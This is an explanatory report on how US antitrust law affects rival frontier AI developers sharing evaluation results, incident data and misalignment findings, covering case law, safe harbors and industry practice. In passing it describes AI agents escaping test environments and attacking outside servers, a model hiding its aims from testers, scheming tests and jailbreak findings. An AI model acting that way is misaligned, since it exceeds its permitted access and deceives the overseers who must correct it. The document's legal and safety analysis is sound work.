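# Competition law safe harbors for sharing dangerous capability findings between rival AI developers

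## What are dangerous capability findings, and why does competition law reach them?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival companies may agree on and, in some circumstances, what they may tell each other. It applies to frontier developers (the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability) as it does to other companies. When these developers test and monitor their models, they sometimes discover that a model could help someone do serious harm, has already caused harm, or behaves in ways they did not intend. Such a discovery is a dangerous capability finding. Competitors with similar models may well have the same problem, so telling them could prevent harm. But telling them can also reveal commercial information that rivals normally keep to themselves, and competition law may restrict that disclosure.

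A safe harbor is any rule or official statement that reduces the legal risk of defined conduct. The weakest kind is an agency's statement that it does not plan to sue, and the strongest is a statute under which the conduct breaks no competition law. In 2024 Anthropic asked for help of this kind, urging US regulators to issue guidance on which safety coordination current antitrust law permits (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

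### What developers find, and why a rival would want to know

An evaluation result shows what a model can do when someone tests it for a harmful ability, such as helping to make a weapon. The industry calls such abilities "capabilities of concern". *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are six large developers, applies the term to abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as weapons development, offensive hacking and model autonomy. A rival that hears of an evaluation result learns that models of similar strength may have the same ability. It may also get a test that its own staff had not thought of. Felstead similarly argues that joint testing can catch dangers that one developer might miss.

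Incident data record harm or near-harm caused by a model or by someone using it. A rival can use these data to fix the same weakness in its own models before that weakness does damage again. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, warned that such an event is unlikely to be the last if the industry fails to learn from it.

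Telling a rival about an incident differs from reporting it to the government. The Frontier Model Forum uses "incident reporting" to mean formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing is voluntary and continuous, runs in several directions, and can include near misses too minor for a formal report. Unlike incident reporting, it gives one developer's information directly to a competitor.

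A misalignment finding is evidence that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, or hides what it is doing. Rivals benefit most from such a finding when the cause is a technique that many developers use, because their own models may have the same fault. Their tests may well miss the fault, since a model that has it may conceal it.

### Three test cases

Antitrust analysis often depends on exactly what one company tells another. The three hypothetical cases below, each involving frontier developers A, B and C, include that detail.

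1. *The evaluation result.* A finds that a model it has not yet released greatly helps a novice plan a biological weapon. A wants to tell B and C what the test was, what the model scored, and what stage of training the model has reached.
2. *The incident.* A's agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own by operating software, leaves its test environment and enters another company's servers. A wants to tell B and C what happened and how the agent got out.
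3. *The misalignment finding.* A discovers that a common training method made one of its models hide its aims from testers. A wants to warn B and C, who probably use the method too.

All three messages have an obvious safety purpose, but they differ in how much competitively sensitive information they carry. Such information lets rivals predict each other's prices, products or timing, and so compete less. The usual worry is that if B knows A's next model is eight months from release, B has less reason to hurry its own model or cut its prices now, which hurts customers even though A and B never agreed to anything.

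The evaluation result is the most delicate of the three on this count. B and C need the test and the score to check their own models, but a score can also hint at how capable A's model is in general. The stage of training has some safety value because it helps B and C judge how soon the same ability might appear in their own systems, but it also helps them estimate when A's product will go on sale. Felstead says that sharing projected release dates and pricing plans could weaken competition, and that competitors with access to an unreleased model might infer market-sensitive facts.

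The incident has much less commercial content, though a full account might reveal what sort of agent A is building and how A contains it. The misalignment finding describes how A makes its product, though it contains no release date. The obvious remedy is to stop using the method. If A, B and C all stop in the same month, three competitors will have made the same change to their products shortly after talking to each other.

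### Section 1 and the need for an agreement

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which Congress passed in 1890, is the main US rule on dealings between competitors. It outlaws any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, these words would prohibit much ordinary business, since even two people who form a partnership stop competing with each other. The Supreme Court therefore decided long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to the antitrust laws.

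Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a model does not violate it, whatever the effect on customers. This distinction matters in a September 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by its own decision but object to them doing so together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that they also do not object to the companies asking for an antitrust exemption.

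The plaintiffs' account of the agreement relies heavily on public statements. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industrywide slowdown, and leaders at the other three companies endorsed it the same day. The plaintiffs sued six days later. It is doubtful that such statements are enough to show an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have rejected the view that section 1 prohibits tacit coordination, in which rivals watch each other and move in parallel without any understanding between them.

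If A privately tells B and C about a finding, that is not in itself an agreement to act on it. But an exchange of information can be evidence of an unlawful agreement, and in some circumstances it can be illegal in itself, as the Department of Justice explained in a paper on the subject. If B and C both postponed a launch the week after hearing from A, a plaintiff could plausibly claim that they had agreed to do so.

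### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two main standards. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without proof of harm, and defendants cannot offer a justification. The FTC gives price fixing, market division and bid rigging as examples. Agreements to restrict output ordinarily fall under the same rule, according to Felstead.

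Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The FTC describes this as a flexible inquiry into what the companies agreed, what harm could follow, and whether they reasonably need the agreement to obtain the benefits. An intermediate "quick look" applies to arrangements whose harm would be plain to anyone with a rudimentary understanding of economics.

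If A only passes on its findings, the rule of reason is the more likely standard in all three test cases. The per se rule becomes a serious risk once the developers start discussing what they will each do next. For example, an understanding that none of them will release a model until all three have fixed the problem looks a lot like a restriction of output.

The rule of reason counts only benefits to competition, such as lower prices or better products. This is awkward for safety work, because it is not obvious that preventing a catastrophe qualifies. One antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought that agencies and courts should not offset competitive harm with other kinds of benefits, and added that the Supreme Court's decision in the National Society of Professional Engineers case arguably forbids doing so.

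A careful developer would therefore describe the benefit in competitive terms. FTC staff accepted roughly this reasoning when money-transmission companies wanted to share a database of agents they had dropped for breaking the law or company policy. According to the FTC, the staff concluded that the exchange was unlikely to help the companies coordinate on price and could make it cheaper to comply with money-laundering laws, which benefits consumers. A similar argument seems open to A, since a model that does not deceive its testers is a better product, though the argument is harder to make about the stage of training.

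### Who can sue

The Justice Department can bring civil antitrust cases, and it alone can bring criminal ones. The statutory maximum criminal penalty is a $100 million fine for a company, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. A company's fine can exceed that maximum if the illegal gain or the victims' loss was large enough. Prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing, so they are unlikely to prosecute a good-faith warning about a dangerous model.

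The FTC enforces the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition", rather than the Sherman Act. The difference matters little to a defendant, because the FTC's statute covers every violation of the Sherman Act and some further conduct. State attorneys general can also sue, in federal court on behalf of their residents or under their own state's antitrust law.

Private plaintiffs, meaning customers, competitors and anyone else whom a violation has injured in their business or property, bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC. The main reason is the money they can recover. Under the U.S. *Clayton Act* of 1914, a successful private plaintiff recovers treble damages (three times the proven loss), plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. Antitrust cases are expensive to bring, and according to an FTC paper on private enforcement, the law offers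 these sums to give private parties an adequate incentive to sue. State attorneys general who sue for their residents also recover treble damages.

Small losses can add up to a large judgment under this system because one suit can cover a whole class of customers. If a court found that an unlawful exchange had cost each of ten million subscribers $20, the total loss would be $200 million and the tripled judgment would be $600 million, before legal fees.

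The Clayton Act also gives plaintiffs four years to bring a damages claim, so a developer that shared a finding in December 2026 could face a suit as late as 2030, under a different president and different agency heads.

The developer might still win such a case. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that uncertainty can deter companies from safety work that would probably survive a legal challenge, because the legal, financial and reputational burden of a case may outweigh what they expect to gain. A developer that shares a finding bears the burden of doing so, while most of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public, so even a small legal risk can be enough to stop it from sharing.

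### Five kinds of protection, strongest first

Several existing routes to safety cooperation offer "different degrees of protection and oversight", according to a summary of *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an article by the antitrust lawyer Miller. The protections are easiest to compare by which plaintiffs each would stop.

| Protection | What changes for the defendant | Which plaintiffs it stops |
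|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The defined conduct is not a violation | All of them under federal law; under state law only if the statute extends that far |
| Affirmative defense | The defendant wins if it proves that it met the statute's conditions | The same plaintiffs, but only once the defendant has proved its case |
| Guaranteed rule of reason | No court may condemn the conduct per se | None, though each must now show harm to competition |
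| Limit on damages | A winning plaintiff recovers its actual loss and no more | None, though private plaintiffs have less reason to sue |
| Statement of enforcement intention | The agency says that it does not now plan to sue | Only the agency that made the statement, and only until it changes its mind |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides that exchanging certain information about cyber threats "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". When a message clearly fits an exemption like this, a court can end the case without asking whether competition suffered. The parties may still dispute what the exemption covers. For example, an exemption for evaluation results might cover a developer's test and score but leave unclear whether the developer could also share the model's stage of training.

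An affirmative defense can cover the same conduct, but the defendant has to prove that it qualifies, for instance by showing that it acted in good faith or followed an approved procedure. Courts often cannot settle such questions until the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, so a developer with a good defense may still pay for most of a lawsuit.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (the Research and Production Act), which covers joint research ventures and standards bodies, guarantees review under the rule of reason and limits damages. The guarantee removes the risk of automatic condemnation and, given how prosecutors choose their cases, probably most of the risk of prosecution. The limit on damages would reduce the $600 million judgment in the example above to $200 million. A plaintiff could still ask a court to order an end to the exchange.

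Statements of enforcement intention include general guidelines and the business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge proposed conduct. They are the easiest protection to obtain because Congress need not act. They are also the easiest to lose, and in December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Felstead points out that private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what an agency has said.

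Even so, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its experts about rivals who coordinate the rollout of new capabilities, a harder case than sharing a finding, most wanted guidance and almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. Guidance from the agencies would not have barred the four subscribers from filing their suit in September 2026.

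## What do rival developers share now, and what do they hold back?

Frontier developers already share some safety information, despite the legal risk. The main known channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Outside the Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is harder to find out what the companies withhold and why.

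### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all of the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from frontier models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies would share and to set up legal protections. The agreement covers three categories of information:

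- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can tell each other who may be attacking and by what means.
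- *Capabilities of concern* are, as before, abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The evaluation result fits the Forum's description most easily of the three test cases, because helping a novice plan a biological weapon is plainly a capability of concern. But the description does not mention a model's stage of training, so it is unclear whether A could share that too.

The incident fits less naturally, because "threats" here means attacks on models, and A's agent was the attacker. A could perhaps present the escape as evidence of model autonomy, which the Forum counts as a capability of concern. The misalignment finding could count as a flaw that undermines a model's intended function. But the Forum's examples of such flaws are jailbreaks and other ways outsiders get around a model's safeguards, and nobody attacked the model that hid its aims from A's testers.

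The agreement also restricts how members may use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, including better safeguards, new evaluations and incident response plans. B could probably use A's warning to change how it trains its models, since the list includes safety-specific development practices, but it could not use A's test score to decide when to launch a product. This restriction addresses the main antitrust worry about sharing, but it must be hard to enforce because B's staff cannot forget what A has told them.

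In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. None of these examples is a finding about what a particular company's model can do. Members may have exchanged such findings privately, but the Forum has not described a case.

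The Forum has described the agreement's scope but does not appear to have published its text. In its public accounts, the Forum does not say how many exchanges have taken place, which companies contributed, or whether any exchange concerned an unreleased model. It says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law but does not explain how. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an outside assessment of developers' reporting practices, also found the details of implementation and use unclear.

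The agreement also leaves out some companies that would need a warning. SpaceXAI does not belong to the Forum, and neither do any startups, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* pointed out. The Forum said in its February update that it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

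In the best-documented exchange between rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their results in August.

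In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models generally followed a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, whereas o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best in tests for scheming, in which a model deceives people or secretly works against them. Opus 4 did worse in these tests when it reasoned before answering than when it did not.

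Anthropic found none of the four OpenAI models it tested seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). o3 behaved most robustly, while the other three were more willing to cooperate with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from either company's results, partly because each company knew its own models much better than its rival's.

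The exercise resembles the first and third test cases because each company learned about dangerous or deceptive behavior in a model. But it carried much less antitrust risk. Every model tested was already on the market, so the tests could not reveal when a product would go on sale, and both customers and competitors could read the results. The exercise was also less useful for safety because the public was already using the models, and by the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which the tests did not cover.

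Felstead suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulatory scrutiny. This is his conjecture, and he does not attribute it to either company. An obvious alternative is that a developer might not want its closest competitor to examine its next product, even if no antitrust law existed.

OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and discussed how to make future rounds easier, but it is unclear whether another round has taken place. In March 2026, Felstead still gave the 2025 exercise as his example of joint testing, which suggests that the companies had not publicly repeated it by then.

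### Distillation and the talks of September 2026

In 2026 the developers also began to cooperate against adversarial distillation, the practice of copying another company's model by training on its outputs without permission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed early in the year that Chinese developers were doing this on an industrial scale. Distillation matters for safety because the copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards.

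Bloomberg reported that by April the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) summarized that report in comments to the US antitrust agencies. It added that the companies were unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other and that clearer rules would help them do more.

Pooling information helps because each developer sees only the requests sent to its own models. Companies could usefully compare clues such as the accounts and networks behind suspicious requests, patterns in how those accounts behave, and coded fingerprints of the prompts they send. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they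 "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

The distinction between identifying and countering distillation makes legal sense because companies need only exchange information to identify it, but might have to act together to counter it. For instance, they could all limit early access to their new models so that a distiller cannot switch to another supplier. Just Security warned that such coordination could look like a per se illegal restriction of output.

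Less is known about the cooperation that OpenAI disclosed on September 15, 2026. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared this to safety cooperation between airlines and said the companies did not need an antitrust waiver.

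Lehane may have been referring to talks about a standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing one before Amodei's essay of September 12. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described a plan to launch the body by early 2027, with standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents. None of these reports mentions an actual exchange of evaluation results, incident data or misalignment findings.

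### Does fear of antitrust law explain the gaps?

Meserole's testimony is the best evidence that fear of antitrust law limits what developers tell each other. He is a named witness who works with all six companies, and he identified a specific conversation they had not had. Rivalry would ordinarily lead a developer to withhold information that helps its competitors. But all the companies would benefit from this conversation because they have a strong commercial interest in stopping others from copying their models, so legal caution is a more convincing explanation than usual.

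This is harder to apply to the three test cases. A wants to pass on a warning, which is closer to identifying a problem than to acting together against it. The companies' lawyers have also already approved an agreement that covers capabilities of concern, though antitrust law probably made it narrower and slower to negotiate.

In the written *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) asked more broadly for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under both antitrust law and export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. Even with an antitrust safe harbor, a developer's lawyers might therefore hold back a detailed evaluation result because of export controls.

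Developers have made similar requests for years, as Anthropic did in 2024. These requests show that the companies consider the law unclear, but they are not evidence that a lawyer has ever stopped one of them from sending a warning.

According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say in off-the-record meetings that caution among in-house lawyers is a central reason the companies don't collaborate more. This is plausible because antitrust advice takes time, and a busy researcher who notices a problem in a common training method may not bother to ask for permission to call a counterpart at another company. Getting advice might be harder still at a smaller developer with fewer lawyers.

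Nobody outside those meetings can check these accounts, and the Just Security article is not a neutral source. Its writers drafted a proposal for legislation on the subject through the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the sponsors of the Schiff-Banks bill, which would protect some safety cooperation from antitrust claims. However, evidence from cybersecurity gives their account some independent support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because advisers had warned them of antitrust concerns, and as antitrust enforcers, the agencies had little reason to exaggerate that problem.

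Even if the fear is real, it may not be the main obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and antitrust law accounts for only part of that list. The other fears seem at least as important in the test cases:

- A's evaluation result could save B and C months of work on their own tests, and A would get nothing in return unless they reciprocated.
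- A's account of the incident could help the company whose servers the agent entered to sue A. It could also damage A's reputation if it leaked.
- A's misalignment finding would reveal how A trains its models, which is among its most valuable trade secrets. A would also have to admit to competitors that one of its models had deceived its testers.

Just Security considers antitrust fear a central factor but concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by looking after itself even though all would gain from cooperating. A safe harbor would reduce the legal risk of cooperating but would leave most of the incentive not to cooperate in place.

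Antitrust fear probably delays and narrows some exchanges, especially those that lead toward joint action. There is much less evidence that it is the main reason developers would withhold a finding like A's. A record of specific warnings that a company's lawyers stopped its researchers from sending would be better evidence, but no developer appears to have published one.

Developers also stand to gain from blaming antitrust law, because it is a more flattering reason for silence than protecting trade secrets and it supports the case for an exemption that could be commercially valuable. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said in September 2026 that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because regulation can keep new competitors out. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, called the large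 companies' proposals "a cartel by another name" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere competes with those companies.

Lehane says OpenAI needs no waiver, even though his company would presumably benefit from one. But OpenAI was already talking to its rivals when he said this, and a company in that position is unlikely to suggest that its talks might be illegal. He may also disagree less than it seems with Amodei, who wants the government to run or at least permit such cooperation, because Amodei had in mind a slowdown as well as an exchange of safety information.

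## Is sharing such findings lawful without any safe harbor?

Sharing such findings is usually lawful without a safe harbor. Lehane's view that OpenAI needs no waiver fits the case law on information exchange fairly well, as long as the companies tell each other about dangers and leave out their commercial plans. Miller also thinks that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. However, no US court appears to have ruled on an exchange of dangerous capability findings, so a developer's lawyers have to reason from cases in other industries, which involved cardboard boxes, wallboard and the salaries of oil company managers.

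### How courts judge an exchange of information

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the defendants were eighteen companies that supplied about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern United States. When one of them asked a competitor what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, the competitor usually answered, because it expected the same in return. The companies had no agreement on what to charge, but the Supreme Court still found that they had violated section 1. Boxes from different makers were much alike, buyers chose mainly on price, and a company that knew a competitor's price tended to match it. The exchange therefore kept prices within a narrow range.

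The Court treated the expectation of reciprocity as the agreement that section 1 requires. This is a problem for frontier developers, because reciprocity is what would make sharing worthwhile for A. A single unsolicited warning is easier to defend than a standing arrangement like the Frontier Model Forum's. The Forum's members have plainly agreed to exchange information, so the dispute would be about whether the exchange harms competition.

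*Container* left some doubt about whether exchanging prices was always illegal. The Court settled this in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a criminal case against wallboard manufacturers that had phoned each other to check the prices they were offering specific customers. It said that such exchanges are not illegal per se and can make a market more competitive. Their effect depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and exchanges of current prices pose the greatest risk to competition.

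The Court also held that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent. Where the case rests on harmful effects, prosecutors must show that the defendants at least knew their conduct would probably harm competition. A safety team that warns its counterparts about a biological weapon would rarely have that knowledge, so the risk of prosecution seems very small.

The most useful list of factors comes from *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. An employee alleged that fourteen oil and petrochemical companies regularly exchanged detailed data on what they paid managers and professionals, and that this kept salaries down. She did not claim that they had agreed on salaries. The trial court dismissed her case, but the appeals court revived it and held that the exchange could be a violation in itself. It looked at:

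- how many companies compete and how alike their products (or, in this case, jobs) are, because a few similar companies can coordinate more easily
- how old the information is, because current figures and future plans are more useful for coordination than historical ones
- how specific it is, because figures for a named company reveal more than an industry average
- who can see it, because public data may help customers or workers to bargain, whereas secret data help only the companies.

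A plaintiff who challenges the exchange itself must win under the rule of reason, which courts usually apply in steps. The plaintiff must first show that the exchange harmed competition, for example by raising prices or delaying new products. The developers can then respond by showing that it also benefited competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have produced the same benefit. A therefore has a strong reason to leave out of the exchange anything that B and C do not need.

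Enforcers have recently concentrated on companies that collect and distribute data for a whole industry. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which sold meat processors detailed reports based on the processors' own data. *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026), a comment to the antitrust agencies from the policy institute American Action Forum, summarizes the allegations. Agri Stats allegedly circulated sensitive information that helped meat producers raise prices and reduce output, and "loosely anonymized" its reports, which made it easier for a producer to identify a competitor's figures. The 2026 settlement required Agri Stats to end the exchange of competitively sensitive information. A settlement does not bind courts in other cases, but this one suggests that the current administration, like the last, will pursue exchanges it considers harmful.

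The Justice Department took a similar position on RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. ICLE explains that the proposed settlement lets the software use a landlord's own data and public data to recommend rents, but not competitors' confidential data. By contrast, in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case about hotels that all used a single pricing program, which did not pass one hotel's confidential data to another.

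### Applying the factors to the three test cases

Most of these factors weigh against frontier developers. Only a few companies lead the market, a warning is most useful while it is current, and A's message would describe a specific model at a named company. A may also have good reason to keep the message secret, since a test for weapons planning could help a malicious reader plan a weapon.

The subject of the message helps them much more. American Action Forum says that sharing non-economic data is unlikely to raise competitive concerns. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, similarly says in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* that information is sensitive mainly when it is strategic, timely and specific to one company. A description of how a model deceived its testers is timely and specific, but it does not help B predict what A will charge.

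AI models also differ from each other more than cardboard boxes do, which should make coordination harder. But the jobs in *Todd* varied between companies too, and the appeals court thought the oil companies' surveys could make up for this by matching equivalent jobs. A common safety test might have a similar effect if it let competitors rank each other's unreleased models on one scale.

In the first test case, the evaluation result, A can probably share the test method and the nature of the threat without much risk. The score is more sensitive because the model is unreleased. Even if A said only that the model failed a safety test, B could infer that A's launch may slip. The stage of training is riskier still to share, because it is current information about a future product and B has few other ways to get it. Sharing it would not always weaken competition, though. B might relax if A's launch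 was far off but hurry if it was two weeks away, and a plaintiff would have to prove that customers ended up worse off.

The incident is the safest of the three to share, because an account of how the agent got out is mostly about security and describes a past event.

Sharing the misalignment finding is also fairly safe. A gives away part of a trade secret, but antitrust law does not protect a company from losses it chooses to take. The remaining concern is reduced competition in research. If A explained its whole training process, B and C might copy it and stop looking for something better, so A should describe only the faulty step.

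| What A might tell B and C | Likely antitrust risk | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| The test method | Low | Usually needs no change |
| The nature of the threat | Low | Usually needs no change |
| How the agent escaped | Low | Omit product features that had no part in the escape |
| The training method at fault | Low to moderate | Describe only the faulty step |
| The score of a model already on sale | Low, because B and C could test it themselves | Publish the score, if that is safe |
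| The score of an unreleased model | Moderate to high | Say only that a model crossed a danger threshold |
| How far training has progressed | High | Say whether models already on sale might have the same ability |
| A planned release date | High | Leave it out |

These ratings are extrapolations from cases about prices and wages, and a court could disagree with them. They also assume that A says nothing about what it will do next, because a proposal that everyone wait could turn the exchange into an agreement to limit output.

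### What redaction and intermediaries change

Suppose A's researchers draft a message saying that the company's next model, three-quarters of the way through training and due in the spring, scored 71 out of 100 on a test of weapons planning. A's lawyers could cut this to a statement that a model had given a novice substantial help with planning a biological weapon, and attach the test. B and C could then run the test on their own models, which is the most useful thing for them to do. They would know less about how soon to expect the problem, but A could partly make up for this by saying whether the ability is likely to appear in models no stronger than those already on the market.

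The shorter message still reveals to B and C that A has a powerful model. A could hide this by sending the warning through an intermediary, such as the Forum, which would pass it on without A's name. But anonymity works badly in a small group. If only A, B and C take part, B knows that the warning came from either A or C. With six members, B has five candidates, but it may still guess correctly if one company is known to be ahead. The Justice Department alleged the same weakness in Agri Stats' reports.

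An intermediary can reduce antitrust risk more by comparing results than by forwarding them. Each developer could give it a score in confidence and learn only whether its own model had crossed the same threshold as another developer's. A developer can also restrict who receives a warning. If B's safety staff see it but the people who set prices and launch dates do not, a plaintiff will find it harder to argue that the warning changed B's commercial decisions. The Forum's limits on how members may use shared information have the same purpose, as does the principle behind the RealPage settlement that a company should not use its competitors' confidential data to set prices.

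ICLE has proposed that the agencies should presume data sharing is lawful if it meets four conditions: an independent third party runs the arrangement, the data are aggregated or anonymous, nobody shares current prices, output or business plans, and other companies can join on equal terms. ICLE designed these conditions for pools of training data, but A's redacted warning could satisfy them if the intermediary concealed its source. The original draft would fail because it contained a release date.

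All these precautions have drawbacks. If B's researchers don't know that a warning came from A, they can't ask A follow-up questions and may not trust the warning. The simplest alternative is to publish the findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 after testing each other's models. Publication would suit the misalignment finding, since outside researchers could check it and customers would benefit. It would suit the other two cases less, because a weapons-planning test or a detailed escape route could help an attacker.

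### Does a safety purpose justify the exchange?

A could not rely on the defense that the exchange might have prevented a catastrophe. The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work that endangered the public. The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. The Court also pointed out that many products, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, can cause serious harm if companies make them badly, so an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the Act.

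The Court took the same position in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it rejected a request to treat college sports more leniently because of their social aims and said that such requests should go to Congress. Courts have practical reasons to be strict. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

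*Professional Engineers* matters much less when developers only exchange findings than when they jointly delay a release. The engineers' rule directly suppressed price competition, and they justified it on safety grounds. After A's warning, B and C can still set their own prices and release what they like. A defendant needs a justification only once the plaintiff has shown harm to competition. If the message contains nothing of commercial use, the court may never have to decide whether safety counts as a justification.

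The decision becomes a problem for A if the message includes sensitive details. Suppose a plaintiff proves that B held back a price cut because it knew how far A's training had progressed. A could not defend itself by saying that the information might have saved lives, and would have to argue that a safer model is a better product. That differs from the engineers' argument, which failed because it claimed that competition itself was dangerous, and the Court accepted that some professional rules promote competition.

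Lower courts have sometimes shown more sympathy for social aims. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider more fully MIT's defense of a financial aid agreement among elite universities. MIT argued that the agreement opened these universities to more students who could not otherwise afford them. But that argument was partly about giving students more choice, which is a benefit to competition. A developer could cite the case but would be unwise to rely on it.

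### Leaving other developers out

Besides the concern that A, B and C might compete less with each other, a fourth developer, D, might complain that they shut it out. If D never hears about the faulty training method, it may release a flawed model and lose customers to the three companies that knew about the fault. Antitrust lawyers call a joint refusal to deal with a competitor a "group boycott", and it is illegal per se in some circumstances.

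In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court condemned rules that let newspapers in the AP news service keep their local competitors from joining. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court limited the per se rule, holding that courts should not automatically condemn a buying cooperative for expelling a member unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that companies need in order to compete. AI developers probably don't need an occasional safety warning in order to compete, but they might need a shared library of tests if governments or large customers began to insist on those tests before approving a model.

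Project Glasswing has already raised the issue. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld it from the public but gave access to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. The partners would also share information and best practices with each other.

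In an article for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, Singh argued that this arrangement could violate section 1 in more than one way. Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors could secure theirs, and the security company CrowdStrike had access that smaller security companies lacked. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not in the group, and it was unclear how anyone had decided which companies counted as operators of critical infrastructure. Singh also worried that private exchanges among so many powerful companies could lead them to align their behavior in the market.

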